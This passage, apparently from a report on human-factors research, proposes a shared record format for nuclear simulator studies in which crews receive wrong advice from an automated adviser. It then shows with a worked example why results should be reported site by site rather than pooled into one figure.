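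The summaries would need a common format. Each should include:

- the type of plant and simulator, the accident, and the indications that contradicted the advice
- the adviser's type and version, its exact words, its stated confidence, and whether it was right
- what the crew knew about the adviser, how long it had used it, and whether it had caught earlier errors
- the crew's view before the advice, what it checked, what it did, when it did it, and what happened to the plant

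The format should also cover runs in which the crew ignored the adviser, since leaving them out would exaggerate how much crews rely on it. Adding these fields to the records in Korea's HuREX and the NRC's SACADA database would probably be quicker than starting a new database.

The Halden project is a natural place to agree on a format because, according to NEA, its participants include 12 countries and 19 organisations. Its researchers have also begun to build on earlier studies. The programme for the October 2026 meeting includes a study of crew briefings updated with more crews, and a replication of a decision-making study using computer-based procedures. Another talk is about whether the nuclear industry could use "data spaces", in which organisations share data under agreed rules while keeping control of their own.

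Suppose eight crews at each of six sites received wrong advice and none followed it. Each site alone could rule out only rates above 31 per cent, but if the sites are alike, the 48 crews together would lower that upper bound to about 6 per cent. If a seventh site joined and three of its eight crews followed the advice, the overall rate would be only about 5 per cent, which would hide the higher rate at that site. Researchers should therefore publish each site's results and look for differences in training, procedures or displays before using one figure for every plant.
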